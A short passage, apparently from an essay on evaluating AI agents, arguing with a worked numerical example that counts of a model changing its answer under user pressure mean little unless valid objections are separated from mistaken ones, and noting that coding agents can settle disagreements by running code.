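If users are usually right, an agent that never gives way would do worse than one that always does. If the user is right in 70 of 100 factual disagreements and the agent in the other 30, always giving way produces 70 correct answers and never giving way produces 30. An agent that accepts 63 of the 70 valid objections and persuades the user in 20 of the 30 cases where it is right produces 83, and the user has 20 chances to learn. Counting how often a model changes its answer under pressure therefore reveals little unless the count separates valid objections from mistaken ones. In programming, the agent can often settle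 the disagreement by running the code, which also shows the developer why it objected.
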